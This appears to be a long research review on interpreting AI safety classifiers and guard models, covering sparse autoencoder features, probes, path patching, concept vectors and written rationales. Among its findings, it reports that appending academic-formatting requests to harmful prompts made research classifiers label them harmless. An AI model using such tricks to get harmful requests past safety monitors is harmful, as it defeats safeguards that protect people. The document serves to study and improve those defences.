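2. Pool the tokens, so that each prompt has one number per feature. Max-pooling takes the highest strength that a feature reaches anywhere in the prompt. The alternative is to use only the last token, where the model has already processed everything before it.
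3. Fit a logistic regression to the labelled prompts with an L1 penalty. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features with a non-zero coefficient, and the researcher picks the strength that works best on held-out prompts.
4. Rank the features by coefficient. A feature that fires on one prompt in ten thousand hardly affects the verdicts however large its coefficient is, so it also helps to check how often each one fires.
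5. Read the texts on which each top feature fires most strongly, and give the feature a name.

Some problems with reading weights remain even when the inputs have names. A feature can be a suppressor variable, and the L1 penalty keeps one of several near-identical features and drops the rest. The list also describes only the new classifier, which may rely on different things from a raw probe or a guard model trained on the same prompts.

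### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic applied this procedure to prompts related to bioweapons. Dictionary learning is the general method that SAEs carry out. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

The researchers took activations from the middle layer of two models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained classifiers on synthetic prompts. The SAE for Sonnet had a million features. The training data for both SAEs included extra biology text so that the features would describe biology in more detail. For comparison, the researchers also trained linear probes with an L2 penalty on the raw activations.

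Neither classifiers using sparse features nor those using raw activations were clearly better at detection. With max-pooling, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on synthetic test sets. On a test set called "human", presumably because people wrote it, Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data often had a large negative coefficient on a feature that fired on instructions for academic formatting, so a request for that formatting made them more likely to classify a prompt as harmless. This is a shortcut, because someone with bad intentions can ask for the same format.

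Bricken and colleagues then counted how often the feature fired in each dataset. In the first three synthetic sets, it fired on 10–15% of prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless. The classifier's training data came from the same source as the first set, so the coefficient correctly described that data.

To see how much the classifier depended on the feature, Bricken and colleagues set its strength to zero everywhere and retrained. Performance fell on the first three synthetic datasets but not on the fourth and fifth, and it stayed about the same on the "human" set. Removing a shortcut lowers the score on any test set that shares it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the feature was doing useful work. They took the drop as a sign that the spurious correlation ran through several of their datasets.

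They tested this by changing the prompts. Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier gave high probabilities of harm for 300 harmful prompts picked at random from the training data. The researchers then wrote three short additions about how an answer should be presented, each of which strongly activated the formatting feature, and attached each one separately to every prompt. Both classifiers confidently labelled almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless.

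So the raw-activation classifier had learned the shortcut too. To test whether its weights could have revealed the shortcut, Bricken and colleagues read the texts that most strongly activated the entries with the largest weights. Many of the texts that pointed towards "harmless" contained polite thanks. But adding thanks to the harmful prompts had much less effect, and both classifiers still labelled the vast majority harmful.

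This is the best evidence that sparse features can reveal something about a safety classifier that raw weights hide. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the formatting requests were mostly longer than the thanks and said more about the purpose of the answer, and no neutral text of the same length served as a control. Adding text also changes many features at once, so the formatting feature may not be the only cause of the drop in score. The result also comes from small research classifiers of prompts, and the attack used prompts from their own training set.

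**Other languages and encodings.** The third synthetic dataset translates the second into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. On this set the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, the raw-activation classifier changed its verdict on a question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier labelled both versions harmless. They suggest that features may generalise better to unfamiliar formats, but the AUROC gap comes from one dataset and one SAE.

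The easiest classifier to read was a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. A simplified tree of depth two used only three features: one that fired on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens, one on how to turn something into an aerosol, and one on how to keep a pathogen viable. The thresholds were close to zero, so each test in effect checked whether the feature had fired at all. Trees did worse than logistic regression, even at depth five, which the researchers chose using held-out data. Trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations, as one would expect if a single feature is more informative than a single activation value.

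Features worked better when the classifier's prompts carried the same speaker labels as the text used to train the language model and the SAE. Max-pooling gave the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt as using only the last token, and it let features beat raw activations on every synthetic set. But using the last token worked better on the "human" set. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that max-pooling gives the classifier more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic prompts, including shortcuts.

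They also trained a classifier on the residual alone, and it did about as well as those trained on the features or the raw activations. The residual therefore contained about as much usable information on harm as the named features did. The researchers tentatively suggest that their SAEs underestimate how strong each feature is, which leaves some of every feature in the residual. If so, some of the residual's information comes from features that are already named, but w·r can still make up a good part of a raw probe's score.

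### Sparse autoencoders on classifiers themselves

Anthropic's SAEs decomposed the activations of general language models. An SAE trained on a safety classifier could in principle show what the classifier's own training added. Finke and Zollikofer (2025), in *Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard*, trained SAEs on Prompt-Guard-86M, a small open classifier from Meta trained to detect jailbreaks in prompts. They released their code and the trained SAEs, and they say the method works on any classifier in the standard Hugging Face format, which makes their work a useful starting point for studying a small encoder. However, it is a preprint from coursework at ETH Zurich, so it is weak evidence about safety classifiers in general.

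A more ambitious attempt concerns Qwen3Guard, which classifies both prompts and answers. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, wanted to stop a harmful answer while the chatbot is still writing it, without paying people to label individual tokens. They max-pooled the SAE features of labelled safe and unsafe texts and gave each feature j the score

s_j = (average on unsafe texts − average on safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

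For example, a feature that averages 3 on unsafe texts and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, has a score of (3 − 0.5)/(1.5 + 1) = 1. NExT-Guard keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each token, it multiplies each feature's strength by its score, adds up the products, and interrupts the chatbot if the total passes a threshold.

These scores are closer to a pattern than to fitted weights, because they measure each feature separately. A pure suppressor would score about zero and drop out. But if ten of the 32 features respond to violent vocabulary, NExT-Guard counts that vocabulary ten times.

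NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 90.8 on three prompt benchmarks, compared with 84.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard it was built on. On three answer benchmarks, it averaged 84.3, compared with 77.7. All of the improvement on answers comes from SafeRLHF, where F1 rose from 63.2 to 88.8. NExT-Guard did slightly worse than Qwen3Guard on the other two, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. Fang and colleagues chose and weighted the features using the training portions of existing safety datasets, so the method may have adapted to how one benchmark's annotators define harm.

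Annotators also marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. NExT-Guard tended to interrupt near that token, while two guards trained on token labels often interrupted earlier. This suggests that NExT-Guard's selected features respond more to the harmful passage than to alarming words before it.

The most important result for understanding what Qwen3Guard has learned is a control experiment. Fang and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3-8B, which has no safety-classifier training, and still got F1 scores between 80 and 85 using the middle or late layers. Most of what these features detect was apparently already in the underlying model. Fang and colleagues also describe the SAE inconsistently, in one place as a public SAE trained on the base model and in another as one they trained on Qwen3Guard. If it was trained on the base model,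 it may have no feature for anything that the guard training added.

Features can also help explain mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool that collects the texts on which each feature fires and counts the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions for them, so that a user can find the features associated with a particular error. The paper demonstrates the tool on a small encoder that sorts news articles by topic, where one feature was associated with science articles that the classifier had mistaken for business news. On a safety classifier, one could similarly list the features that fire mostly on harmless prompts the classifier blocked, which might have helped explain why the question about protein was blocked. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the tool's rankings show only correlation.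 A feature may be associated with errors because it fires on difficult articles, without affecting the predictions.

### How reliable is a feature's name?

All of this depends on the features' names being right, but the texts on which a feature fires most strongly can be unrepresentative of everything it responds to. SAEfarer's strongest examples for one feature were all about nuclear weapons, but the feature also fired more weakly on international conflict in general. Another feature's strongest examples were about the Space Shuttle, but it also fired more weakly on the word "shuttle" in an article unrelated to space. A classifier's decision can also depend on these weaker activations, which the feature's name doesn't describe.

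The five PhD students who tried SAEfarer ran into a related problem. The tool shows a short snippet around the token where a feature fires, but the feature may fire differently if a user pastes in only that snippet, because the words outside it also affected the original activation.

A more systematic check is to test how well a feature's name predicts when it fires. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,758 safety-related features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot rather than a classifier. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. A language model described each feature from examples. A language model then used the description to predict where the feature would fire in other texts, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

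The average correlation was 0.33 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the descriptions, 0.29 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and 0.19 for QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. Weng and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.2 as good enough for a person to interpret the feature, and 80% of DeepSeek-R1's descriptions met that threshold. The threshold is low, since even a correlation of 0.33 means that the predictions account for about a tenth of the variation in the feature's strength. Part of the shortfall could come from the predicting model, but a description with this score is only a rough guide to the feature.

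Top examples also don't show which texts a feature misses. Suppose a feature fires on 100 texts and 95 of them mention dangerous pathogens, so "dangerous pathogens" looks like a good name. If 500 texts in the dataset mention dangerous pathogens, the feature has missed 405 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of those 500 texts it fires on, is 19%. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to start from texts that fit the name and check how often the feature fires.

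Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about the main function of 20 pornographic websites. Three features generally fired when it answered. One responded to explicit content, and the other two to the form of the web address. For OnlyFans, all three barely fired, even though the model confidently classified the site as adult content. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model either relied on other features or only weakly associates the site with explicit material.

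The same can happen in a safety classifier. If its top feature is "dangerous pathogens" and that feature doesn't fire on a blocked prompt, the topic could still have caused the block through another feature. So a feature that doesn't fire is weaker evidence than one that does. Weng and colleagues describe most of their evidence as correlational, although changing a few of the features shifted the chatbot's behaviour in the expected direction.

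### Do sparse features detect harm as well as raw activations?

If an SAE captured everything relevant to harm, a classifier trained on its features should lose little accuracy. Anthropic's results were encouraging on this point, but later comparisons have mostly favoured raw activations. The largest gaps come from SAEGuardBench, a benchmark by Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 preprint with a single author. It compares eight ways of detecting jailbreaks on six datasets. The AUROC figures for probes were:

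| Model | Probe on raw activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The 0.477 on Llama 3.1 8B is no better than guessing, which suggests a problem, perhaps an SAE that didn't suit the data. The perfect score on the largest model may mean that the harmful and harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart. But the gap is in the same direction for all four models, and Rahman reports that it persists with wider SAEs, at other layers and with nonlinear classifiers.

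Rahman blames how SAEs are trained. Training pushes an SAE to reconstruct activations with low squared error, which depends mostly on the directions that vary most. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to harm, while another is +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, a variance of 1. Leaving out the second direction adds only 1% as much squared error as leaving out the first, but it discards everything the classifier needs. This fits Anthropic's finding that a classifier could detect harmful prompts from the SAE's reconstruction error alone.

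The most careful comparison comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on SAEs. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in prompts, using about 4,000 training examples. The key test used prompts from different sources, jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

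The researchers expected a probe with a few SAE features to do better on this test, because it would have less room to pick up minor shortcuts. The opposite happened:

- An ordinary probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks.
- The best single feature did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set.
- About 20 features were enough to fit the training set and do well on similar prompts, but this probe did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
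- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap.
- A probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so a good probe has to combine many concepts. Or the concept may exist, and the SAE may have failed to learn it. If the first explanation is right, a better SAE wouldn't help much, and any short list of features would only partly describe what the raw probe does. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Partly because of these results, the team moved away from basic research on SAEs.

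Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the online discussion that such experiments don't test SAEs at all. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers, because classifiers that use only a few concepts may not generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let a person use the names to decide which features the classifier may rely on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, since a good SAE should at least have come close. The gap is evidence against using SAE features as detectors, but weaker evidence about whether they are useful for inspection.

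At least one comparison has favored SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025, peer-reviewed) tested SAE features on a range of safety-critical classification tasks. Classifiers using these features reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8, beating both classifiers that used the model's raw activations and classifiers that used only word counts. This is good evidence that SAE features can work well for detection. How much it conflicts with the DeepMind results depends on how strong the raw-activation baseline was.

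In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on a wide variety of datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. For example, Smith and colleagues note that max-pooled SAE features can beat a raw probe on a single token, but they don't consistently beat a raw probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Some of the advantage in Anthropic's study may therefore have come from the pooling.

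Rahman proposes a two-stage design, InterpGuard, that uses each method for what it does best. A raw probe decides whether to flag a prompt, and an SAE then lists the features that fire most strongly on it. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related feature among their top ten. But a feature can fire strongly on a prompt without affecting the probe's score. Multiplying each feature's strength by its w·d would show which features did affect the score, and comparing the sum of these products with w·r would show how much of the score remains unexplained.

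### Finding shortcuts without an SAE

The DeepMind team did find SAEs useful for checking data. Their harmful prompts came from one dataset, HarmBench, and their harmless ones from another, Alpaca. One of the features that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then checked the prompts and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. This also helped the raw probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

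An ordinary probe can expose shortcuts too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a linear probe over a large collection of general text and read the highest-scoring passages. If a harm probe's highest-scoring passages are all instructions and none are questions, a reader can spot the shortcut without an SAE. Bricken and colleagues looked at single entries of the raw activations, whereas a probe's score combines all of them. Their comparison shows that individual raw weights are a poor guide to shortcuts, but it doesn't show whether reading the probe's own top-scoring texts would have revealed the academic formatting.

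Someone reading top-scoring texts has to guess what they have in common. An SAE offers a separate candidate for each property, including properties that lower the score. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on one model can also help check data for a classifier built on another. But training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to try reading top-scoring texts first.

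Marks sees more promise in removing a known shortcut than in finding one. If every harmless prompt in a dataset has academic formatting and no harmful prompt does, a classifier can't learn from the labels alone to ignore the formatting, but a person who recognises the formatting feature can exclude it. *ConceptGuard* (2025) similarly builds a linear safety classifier from a filtered set of SAE features. Marks and his colleagues had earlier used features to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. He acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task, which has made him less confident that the method will succeed on harder ones.

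## How does a verdict form inside a whole guard model?

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features but doesn't show which parts of a guard model produced them. The model's design also allows a split by attention head and by layer, which needs no extra training. This split starts from the guard's last step, which is linear.

### The weights behind "unsafe"

A guard model's score is the difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". A logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability, here the last-layer activation h times the token's output vector:

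score = u·h − s·h = (u − s)·h

Here u is the output vector for "unsafe" and s is the one for "safe". Their difference, w = u − s, is the guard's weight vector. The verdict is "unsafe" when the score is above zero. If the guard can only produce these two tokens, the sigmoid of the score is exactly the probability of "unsafe".

These weights probably contain little information about harm. The underlying language model already had output vectors for such words before guard fine-tuning, and w only measures how much an activation favours one word over the other.

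Finding the right h takes care. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the two logits to get the verdicts of two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on prompts. One of these guards writes two line breaks before its verdict, so taking the logits at the first position gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The researchers now check that the two verdict tokens hold nearly all of the probability at the position they use. They also had to include the space before the verdict word, because the tokeniser makes it part of the token.

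### Splitting the score by component

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the activation at a single token. Every component adds its output to a running total. The total starts as e, the list of numbers that stands for the current token, and ends as the last-layer activation:

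h = e + (outputs of all attention heads) + (outputs of all MLP layers)

Multiplying each term by w gives each component a share of the score. This is direct logit attribution.

An attention head's output is a sum over tokens, so its share can be divided further among those tokens. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the formula for one head and one source token, then adds up these terms over stretches of text to compare two parts of the input. The same sums could separate a guard's policy instructions from the user's request. But in the later layers, the activation at one token contains information from earlier tokens, so a large share for the word "person" doesn't mean that this word alone produced it.

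The formula also leaves out normalisation. Before the last multiplication, the model rescales h, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose h has two entries and w = (1, −1):

| Component | Output | Output times w | After dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | (5.6, 0.8) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| One MLP layer | (2.4, 0.2) | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Everything else | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.20 |
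| Total | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.20 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so the score is 6/5 = 1.2, and the attention head accounts for 80% of it. But deleting the head leaves (1.4, 0.2), which has a root mean square of 1, so the score is still 1.2. The head's output pointed in the same direction as the rest of the vector, so deleting it only made the vector shorter, and normalisation scaled it back to the same length.

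*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual fix, which is to treat the divisor as a constant. The shares then add up exactly for the text being analyzed, as they do in the table, but they still don't predict the effect of deleting a component.

A bigger problem is that direct attribution counts only what a component's output adds directly to the final total. It misses the output's effects through later layers, all of which take it as input. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a later head can amplify or cancel an earlier head's output, so the direct share can even have the wrong sign. A later MLP layer can also turn an output unrelated to the answer into a relevant one. For example, an early head might respond to mentions of weapons, and a later MLP layer might push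 towards "unsafe" only if the prompt also asks for instructions. The early head would get a share near zero even if the verdict depended on it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that when an individual head is deleted from a general language model, other components partly compensate for the loss, and that the amount of compensation is noisy. It measures this self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change expected from removing the head's direct contribution. For example, if deleting a head removes a direct contribution of 2 but lowers the logit by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

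### Path patching, step by step

Path patching deals with indirect effects by changing one component and controlling which later components can respond. It needs two prompts that differ in as little as possible but have the same number of tokens. For a guard, they could be "How do I kill a process?" (A) and "How do I kill a person?" (B). The version in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) takes four runs:

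1. Run the guard on A and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on B, and store the outputs and the score.
3. Run it on B again, but give one component, the sender, its output from A. Hold the components between the sender and a chosen later component, the receiver, at their values from run 2. Save what the receiver now computes.
4. Run it on B once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one. The change in score is the effect of the sender through that receiver.

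If the receiver is the final score, the third run is enough. Researchers usually start with this case to find the heads with the largest direct effects on the score, then use those heads as receivers to find which earlier components feed them.

Versions of path patching differ in what they hold fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the method, holds the other attention heads fixed but recomputes MLP layers and normalisation. A "direct" effect in that paper can therefore pass through an MLP layer. The result also depends on prompt A, because path patching finds only the components that respond differently to the two prompts. Here it would miss a head that responds to "How do I" in both prompts, even if the guard needed that head.

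*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared path patching with multiplying components by output vectors, which ignores normalisation. It tested both methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the task of completing a range of numbers. The results were similar and differed mainly in magnitude, so ignoring normalisation may do little harm when the aim is only to rank components. Both methods measured direct effects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same holds for indirect ones.

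### Tracing a planted shortcut

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) give the clearest example of these methods applied to a text classifier. Their classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, so the results demonstrate a method and are not findings about guard models. But the classifier has the same design as a guard model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and took the difference between the two logits as the score.

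The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a correct analysis should find. In a small part of the 24,862 training reviews, each about two sentences long, they replaced actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They chose arbitrary pairs of actors, such as Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, and trained four models with different pairs. They tested each model on about 10,000 reviews, with the original actor, the "good" actor and the "bad" actor in turn.

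With the planted names in 0.3% of training reviews, the average accuracy was:

| True label | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The "good" actor's name made the models misclassify two thirds of the negative reviews. When names appeared in 1% of reviews, the models misclassified nearly every review in which the name and the true label disagreed. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews, and only 80% of those reviews had the expected label, accuracy on the conflicting cases fell by 4 points.

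To find where this happened, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the "bad" actor and ran path patching against copies in which a random name of the same gender and token length replaced the actor's. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2), in the last layer, had the largest direct effect, and heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller ones. They call these Label Heads. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured "negative" more strongly. No MLP layer had much direct effect.

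They then used the Label Heads as receivers, and this time the MLP layers mattered, especially the first one. The likely explanation is that the first MLP layer adds information about the actor at the name's position, and the Label Heads copy it to the final position, where it changes the verdict. Direct attribution would have missed the first MLP layer's contribution.

To test this route, the researchers gave the model reviews with random names but inserted the "bad" actor's values along this route alone. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11 points, compared with 19.5 when the actual name was present. Accuracy on negative reviews rose by 11.4 points, compared with 16.6. The route therefore carries more than half of the shortcut's effect, but other routes carry a substantial part.

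Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as making a decision before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 works from left to right, so if the activation at an actor's name already favours "negative", later words had no influence on it. To find such tokens, they use Head-based Token Attribution, which first picks the attention heads whose outputs have a large effect on the score. For each token, it then multiplies the attention a head gives the token by how much the score would change if the head gave it full attention. For example, if a head gives a name 40% of its attention and full attention would move the score by 5, the name gets 2.

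Head-based Token Attribution takes one run of the model, whereas LIME needs a thousand or more. The two were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, and both beat integrated gradients. Head-based Token Attribution left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, so it would be easier to set a threshold without labelled examples. In reviews without planted names, it also picked out the "10" in the rating "4/10".

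Eshuijs and colleagues point out that when a model does use context, information about the whole sentence may collect at its last token. The method could then attribute the model's decision to a full stop. Rarer shortcuts also involved more components than common ones. Shortcuts in a real guard might be similarly spread across a much larger network, and nobody knows in advance which two prompts to compare.

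### Concept activation vectors

Someone who already suspects a particular shortcut can ask a more direct question: how does the score change if the activation moves towards that concept? A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction for a concept chosen in advance. To get one, researchers collect texts that contain the concept and random texts that don't, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and take its weight vector v. The classifier's sensitivity to the concept on a text x is then

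S(x) = ∇score(x)·v

where ∇score(x) lists how much the score changes per unit change in each entry of the activation. For a linear probe this list is simply w, so the sensitivity is w·v on every text. In a nonlinear classifier it varies, and researchers summarise it over many texts.

In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) summarized the sensitivities with two scores. The direction score is the share of texts with a positive sensitivity. The magnitude score, which they introduced, is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of texts. If four texts have sensitivities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the direction score is 3/4 = 0.75 and the magnitude score is 0.6/4 = 0.15.

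The researchers tested three small encoders that detect abusive language, mostly in people's posts rather than in prompts or AI answers. They suspected that the encoders treated any negative description of a protected group as abuse, even in a sentence that condemns such descriptions. They built a concept of negative description from sentences of the form "[group] are [word]", using 368 words for disgust and anger, and measured how sensitive the encoders were to it on 2,000 tweets.

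For comparison, they took 280 sentences from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers. Half used hateful descriptions and half objected to them. The researchers calculated accuracy at every threshold, averaged it, and subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that can't tell the two halves apart gets about 0.5. The results, with the score for random concepts in brackets, were:

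| Classifier, by training data | Over-reliance on the challenge set | Direction score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

TweetEval ranks worst on both the magnitude score and the challenge set, but the direction score doesn't distinguish it from Jigsaw. Nejadgholi and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test with unprotected groups, such as doctors and football players, and with separate concepts for disgust, anger, sadness and fear. They conclude that the internal measure is preferable because it doesn't require a labelled challenge set.

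Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The internal measure found the worst of the three classifiers, but it didn't reliably rank the other two or show which emotion caused the most mistakes. On the challenge sets for all four emotions, Jigsaw relied on the concept less than Civil Comments did, but its magnitude score was never lower and usually higher. Disgust had the highest magnitude score in both classifiers, yet both performed best on the disgust examples. Each single-emotion challenge set also had only 80 sentences.

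Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge a classifier on its own, or taking a low score as proof that it has no flaw. All the concept sentences followed one short template, while the random examples were ordinary tweets, so the vector v may partly represent the template. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' image probes detected objects fairly well without any examples of them, which shows how easily this can happen. A CAV is also a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so some of its entries may only cancel noise. Some researchers instead use the difference between the average activations, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe as more robust to noise.

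### Can a written rationale replace these methods?

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If that text showed what determined the verdict, path patching would be unnecessary. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which introduced one such guard, argues that reasoning improves performance, explainability and handling of unfamiliar cases.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) is the main challenge to this view. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples, which include a written rationale and labels for the prompt, the answer and whether the answer was a refusal. One version was trained to write the rationale and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. Everything else stayed the same, and Na repeated each training three times. The average F1 was 81.35 with the rationale and 81.42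 without it. The released GuardReasoner of that size, which had a longer training procedure, reached 82.05. Na's LeanGuard, a small encoder that writes no rationale, reached 82.90, but its newer pretraining makes that comparison less controlled.

This is good evidence that a guard doesn't need the rationale to be accurate on standard benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether a guard that writes one relies on it. To test this, Na generated new rationales for the same inputs and found that the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of the inputs. He also trained a linear probe on the guard's activation at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard has effectively decided before it writes the rationale, and that the rationale justifies the decision.

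Neither test quite establishes that. New rationales from the same guard probably make much the same argument, so we would expect a stable verdict whether or not it depends on the rationale. The probe shows that information about the verdict is present early, but as Zhang and colleagues caution about their own probes of guards, information that a probe can read isn't necessarily information that the guard uses to reach its verdict. A stronger test would replace the rationale with one that supports the opposite verdict. Na presents the mechanism as an observation and limits his claims to guards trained to write rationales, excluding those that use tools or separate verifiers.

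*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for a guard that handles text and images. New rationales changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text, and longer rationales were no more likely to be correct. The reasoning guard performed better only on image tests.

Removing parts of the rationale is more informative than generating a new one. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 general language models changed their answers when one sentence of their reasoning was deleted. Deleting a sentence changed Grok-4's answer only 1.4% of the time on sentiment classification, in its reasoning mode, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54% of the time on maths problems. Some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini, depended on their written steps. None of these models is a guard, but labelling a prompt as harmful seems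 closer to judging sentiment than to solving a maths problem. Na similarly expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps or rules that interact.

The best evidence for reasoning guards comes from *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its guard feeds its activations back in as input a few times before giving a verdict on a prompt or answer, so it reasons without writing. At three model sizes, it beat versions trained only on labels by 1.19 to 2.07 points of F1, so extra computation before the verdict seems to help. But versions that wrote rationales scored between 0.20 points below and 0.66 points above the label-only ones, so the benefit didn't depend on the text. All of these models started from GuardReasoner, which had already been trained on rationales, so even the label-only versions may have benefited from them.

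When an auditor wants an explanation, a second model writes one from the conversation and the guard's activations. Another language model judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable for the largest guard, compared with 83.8% for a version of the second model that received only the conversation. Because explanations written without the guard's activations were rated almost as highly, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what caused the verdict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations don't establish causal faithfulness, and they include a case in which a fluent explanation supports a wrong verdict.

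## Do classifiers respond to harmful meaning or to wording?

Researchers can test an explanation of what a classifier responds to, such as a list of top features, a traced attention head or a written rationale, by using it to predict scores on new texts. For example, suppose the feature with the largest weight in a prompt probe seems to represent dangerous pathogens. Then replacing "anthrax" with "yeast" in a prompt should lower the score, and a crossword clue about anthrax should score higher than one about yeast, although both are harmless. If only this feature changes, researchers can also use its weight to predict how much the score will change.

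A classifier could respond to what the writer wants to do, or to words and phrasing that usually appear in harmful requests. The most useful predictions are those on which these two accounts disagree.

| Prompt | If the classifier responds to meaning | If it responds to wording |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | Harmful | Harmful |
| How do I make sure my neighbour never wakes up? | Harmful | Harmless |
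| How do I kill a Python process? | Harmless | Harmful |
| How do I bake bread? | Harmless | Harmless |

Many test sets contain mostly prompts like the ones about killing a person and baking bread, and a classifier can get 99% of those right by counting words. Only prompts like the other two can show whether it responds to meaning or to wording. A real classifier may use both, so the tests have to measure how much each contributes.

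### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top-scoring texts | A property that the highest-scoring texts share | Whether that property raises the score |
| Delete words | The score depends on those words in that text | Whether the classifier is reacting to a broken sentence |
| Compare pairs that share words but differ in intent | The classifier uses more than the shared words | Whether it uses intent or the few words that differ |
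| Score harmless text phrased like harmful text | The phrasing is enough for a "harmful" verdict | Which part of the phrasing matters |
| Insert neutral text | How much any added text moves the score | Anything about harm, unless compared with another edit |

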